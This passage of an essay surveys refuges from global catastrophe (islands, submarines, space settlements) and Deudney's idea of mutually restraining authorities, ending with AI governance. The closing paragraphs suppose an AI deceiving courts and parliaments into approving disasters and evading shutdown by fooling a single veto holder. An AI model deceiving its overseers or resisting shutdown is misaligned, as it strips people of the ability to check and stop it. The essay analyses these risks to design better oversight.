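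Beckstead points out that the world already has many accidental refuges. Switzerland has enough shelter places for its whole population, with food for four and a half months. An American nuclear submarine carries more than 100 people and can stay under water for over 90 days. More than 100 peoples live largely cut off from everyone else and know how to survive without modern technology. A new refuge would add very little to the world's stock of people, food or skills, though it might bring all of these together in a well-organised group isolated from the disaster. Beckstead suspects that ordinary work to prevent pandemics and nuclear war would do more good. *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, by Seth Baum and colleagues, offers a more hopeful view, that refuges "show much promise".

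Whole countries could serve as refuges too. *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats*, by Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, combines 14 measures into a score from 0 to 1 for how well an island nation could preserve a technological society through a severe pandemic. Australia scored highest at 0.71, followed by New Zealand at 0.64 and Iceland at 0.58. The scores rank the islands and are not probabilities of survival. Boyd and Wilson have also studied which islands could feed themselves if smoke from a nuclear war blocked the sun.

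An island that can feed itself may still run short of fuel and medicine. *No Place to Hide?*, a review of which regions would best withstand a global catastrophe, warns that both can quickly become a problem for islands that do not make their own. The main cost of an island refuge is therefore storing these goods, or keeping factories to make them when imports would be cheaper. Small refuges need less, and *Islands as refuges for surviving*, by Alexey Turchin and Brian Green, rates converted nuclear submarines among the most cost-effective options.

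Stored food and medicine expire, and people's willingness to stay isolated can also run out. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American research group, treats China and Western Australia as real pandemic refuges because both kept COVID-19 from spreading widely for about two years. China then struggled to contain Omicron, and Western Australia chose to reopen its borders. China is not an island, so determination and control over movement can evidently provide some of the isolation that an ocean would, at least for a while.

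An island refuge survives by closing its borders rather than intervening to rescue others, as an outside power would. Australia could join a coalition against a hegemon, but it would then become a target and lose much of its value as a refuge. Refuges are therefore reserves of survivors, much like the America where Gibbon thought European civilisation might revive. The survivors could shape what came next only if the catastrophe had also destroyed the hegemon.

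### Settlements in space

Space settlements could in principle serve as a far more distant reserve. The Space Review's *Not so dark skies* argues that they could survive a nuclear war or pandemic that killed everyone on Earth, and later repopulate the planet. It also expects that even a superintelligent AI might find the vacuum between settlements hard to cross. But a radio message takes only about three to 22 minutes to reach Mars, which is between 54.6 million and 401 million kilometres away. A hostile AI system on Earth could therefore reach a settlement that ran on AI and accepted software from Earth.

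No such settlement exists. In July 2026 Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, said he hoped to take tens of thousands of people to a Moon base within ten years. He admitted that this was an outrageous figure when only about a dozen people have ever been there, Folk (2026) reports in *Elon Musk afirma que SpaceX enviará 'miles' de personas a la Luna*. A month later he told investors about plans for satellite factories on the Moon, according to Kovac in *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon*. SpaceX had just lost $542 million on launches in its first quarter as a public company. Baum and colleagues suggest sharing the cost of a space refuge with scientific or commercial missions.

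A settlement in space could not sit unused until an emergency, because its air and water systems would need constant repair. Until it could make its own spare parts, medicines and chips, it would depend on supplies launched from Earth, and a hegemon that controlled the launches could defeat it by withholding them.

Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks that successful space settlement would be worse than failure. In *Dark Skies* (2020), he argued that people should not settle space for at least several centuries because doing so would make war and domination more likely. He had made much of this case in an earlier interview, *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future* (2016), where he described three ways in which expansion could put Earth under one strict government.

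A state that controlled the space around Earth could shoot down at everyone else and would in effect rule the planet. Large structures built in orbit for peaceful purposes, such as supplying energy, would give their owner much the same power. If people on other worlds became rivals, Earth's states would have to unite under one command to defend themselves. Deudney also expects the colonies to be "micro-totalitarian". Bowen explains in a review of *Dark Skies* that people cannot live outside their habitat, so they cannot easily escape whoever runs it.

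Deudney's fear that someone would steer an asteroid into Earth is the weakest part of the argument. The Space Review replies that asteroids make poor weapons because an attacker would have to change an asteroid's path years or decades ahead, with great precision, while astronomers were tracking it. Nuclear weapons are easier to hide and aim. The review also points out that countries that became totalitarian did not face much greater threats than other countries, which weakens the claim that rival worlds would push Earth towards tyranny.

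The Space Review has a much poorer answer to the danger from orbit. It says the threat would end if one power controlled both Earth and the space around it, but that power would be the world government Deudney fears. The danger would also come well before any settlement could help, because a state can put weapons in orbit long before a colony on Mars can make its own chips.

A large, self-sufficient space settlement could eventually restore balance on Earth from outside, as Britain and America did in Europe. Of the reserves in this section, it would most resemble an outside power. Deudney expects Earth to be at a disadvantage against people spread across the solar system, so they might be able to defeat a hegemon on Earth. But they might also conquer the planet, as Macedon and Rome conquered the Greeks, and that risk is greater with this reserve than with the others.

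### Authorities that can stop one another

Deudney would replace the outside check with an internal one. In *The Philadelphian system* (1995), he describes what he calls *negarchy*, an order between anarchy, where no common authority exists, and hierarchy, where one authority commands the rest. As the Carnegie Council explains in a review of his later book *Bounding Power*, the members of a negarchy create order mainly by restraining one another.

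Deudney's historical example is the American union from 1787 to 1861. The union was not a full state, because it had no monopoly on the legitimate use of force and its members kept their own militias. Nor were the members fully independent, since they could not make treaties with foreign powers. Deudney wants a similar division of control over nuclear weapons. For example, a worldwide agency might hold part of the launch codes and release it only under agreed conditions. Neither a government nor the agency could then fire the weapons alone.

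The American example ended in a civil war that killed more than 600,000 people. We can also learn little from it about a closed system, because fear of foreign attack helped bring the states together and they had a continent to expand into. For decades Congress kept the number of slave and free states roughly equal as it admitted new ones, but the quarrel over slavery in new territories later helped break up the union. A worldwide negarchy would have no foreign enemy to unite it and no new territory to divide, and we cannot tell from this case whether that would make it more or less stable.

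For AI, governments could require several authorities to agree before anyone trained a very powerful model or gave an AI command of weapons. But the authorities might all rely on the same AI for advice. An AI that wrote the reports used by both a court and a parliament could stop them from acting as checks without abolishing either. Suppose three authorities must agree, and each has a 10 per cent chance of using an AI that would deceive it into approving something disastrous. If the risks are independent, all three will be deceived one time in a thousand. If they use the same AI, all three will be deceived one time in ten, so requiring three approvals protects no better against this deception than requiring one.

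The best reply is that only one authority has to stay independent, because each can block a decision alone. If all three share an AI that has a 10 per cent risk of deceiving them, moving one to a separately built AI with the same risk cuts the chance that all are deceived to 1 per cent. That authority could instead rely on people who know how to investigate without AI. Separate models and manual skills might therefore be enough to make a veto meaningful, even if they are too weak to win a war.

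But people who work without AI need time. Deudney warned in the 1980s that the speed of nuclear missiles would tempt governments to let machines decide when to fire, and he recommends slowing weapons down as well as dividing control over them. An authority that checks AI decisions by hand would likewise need the power to make everyone else wait.

Vetoes can also protect a dangerous AI. If all three authorities had to agree to shut it down, it would need to deceive only one of them to keep running. A better rule would require all three to renew the AI's permission to run at regular intervals and let any one of them stop it immediately. A single authority could then interrupt essential services by mistake or to win a political dispute, so governments would probably accept this rule only if people could keep those services running without AI.
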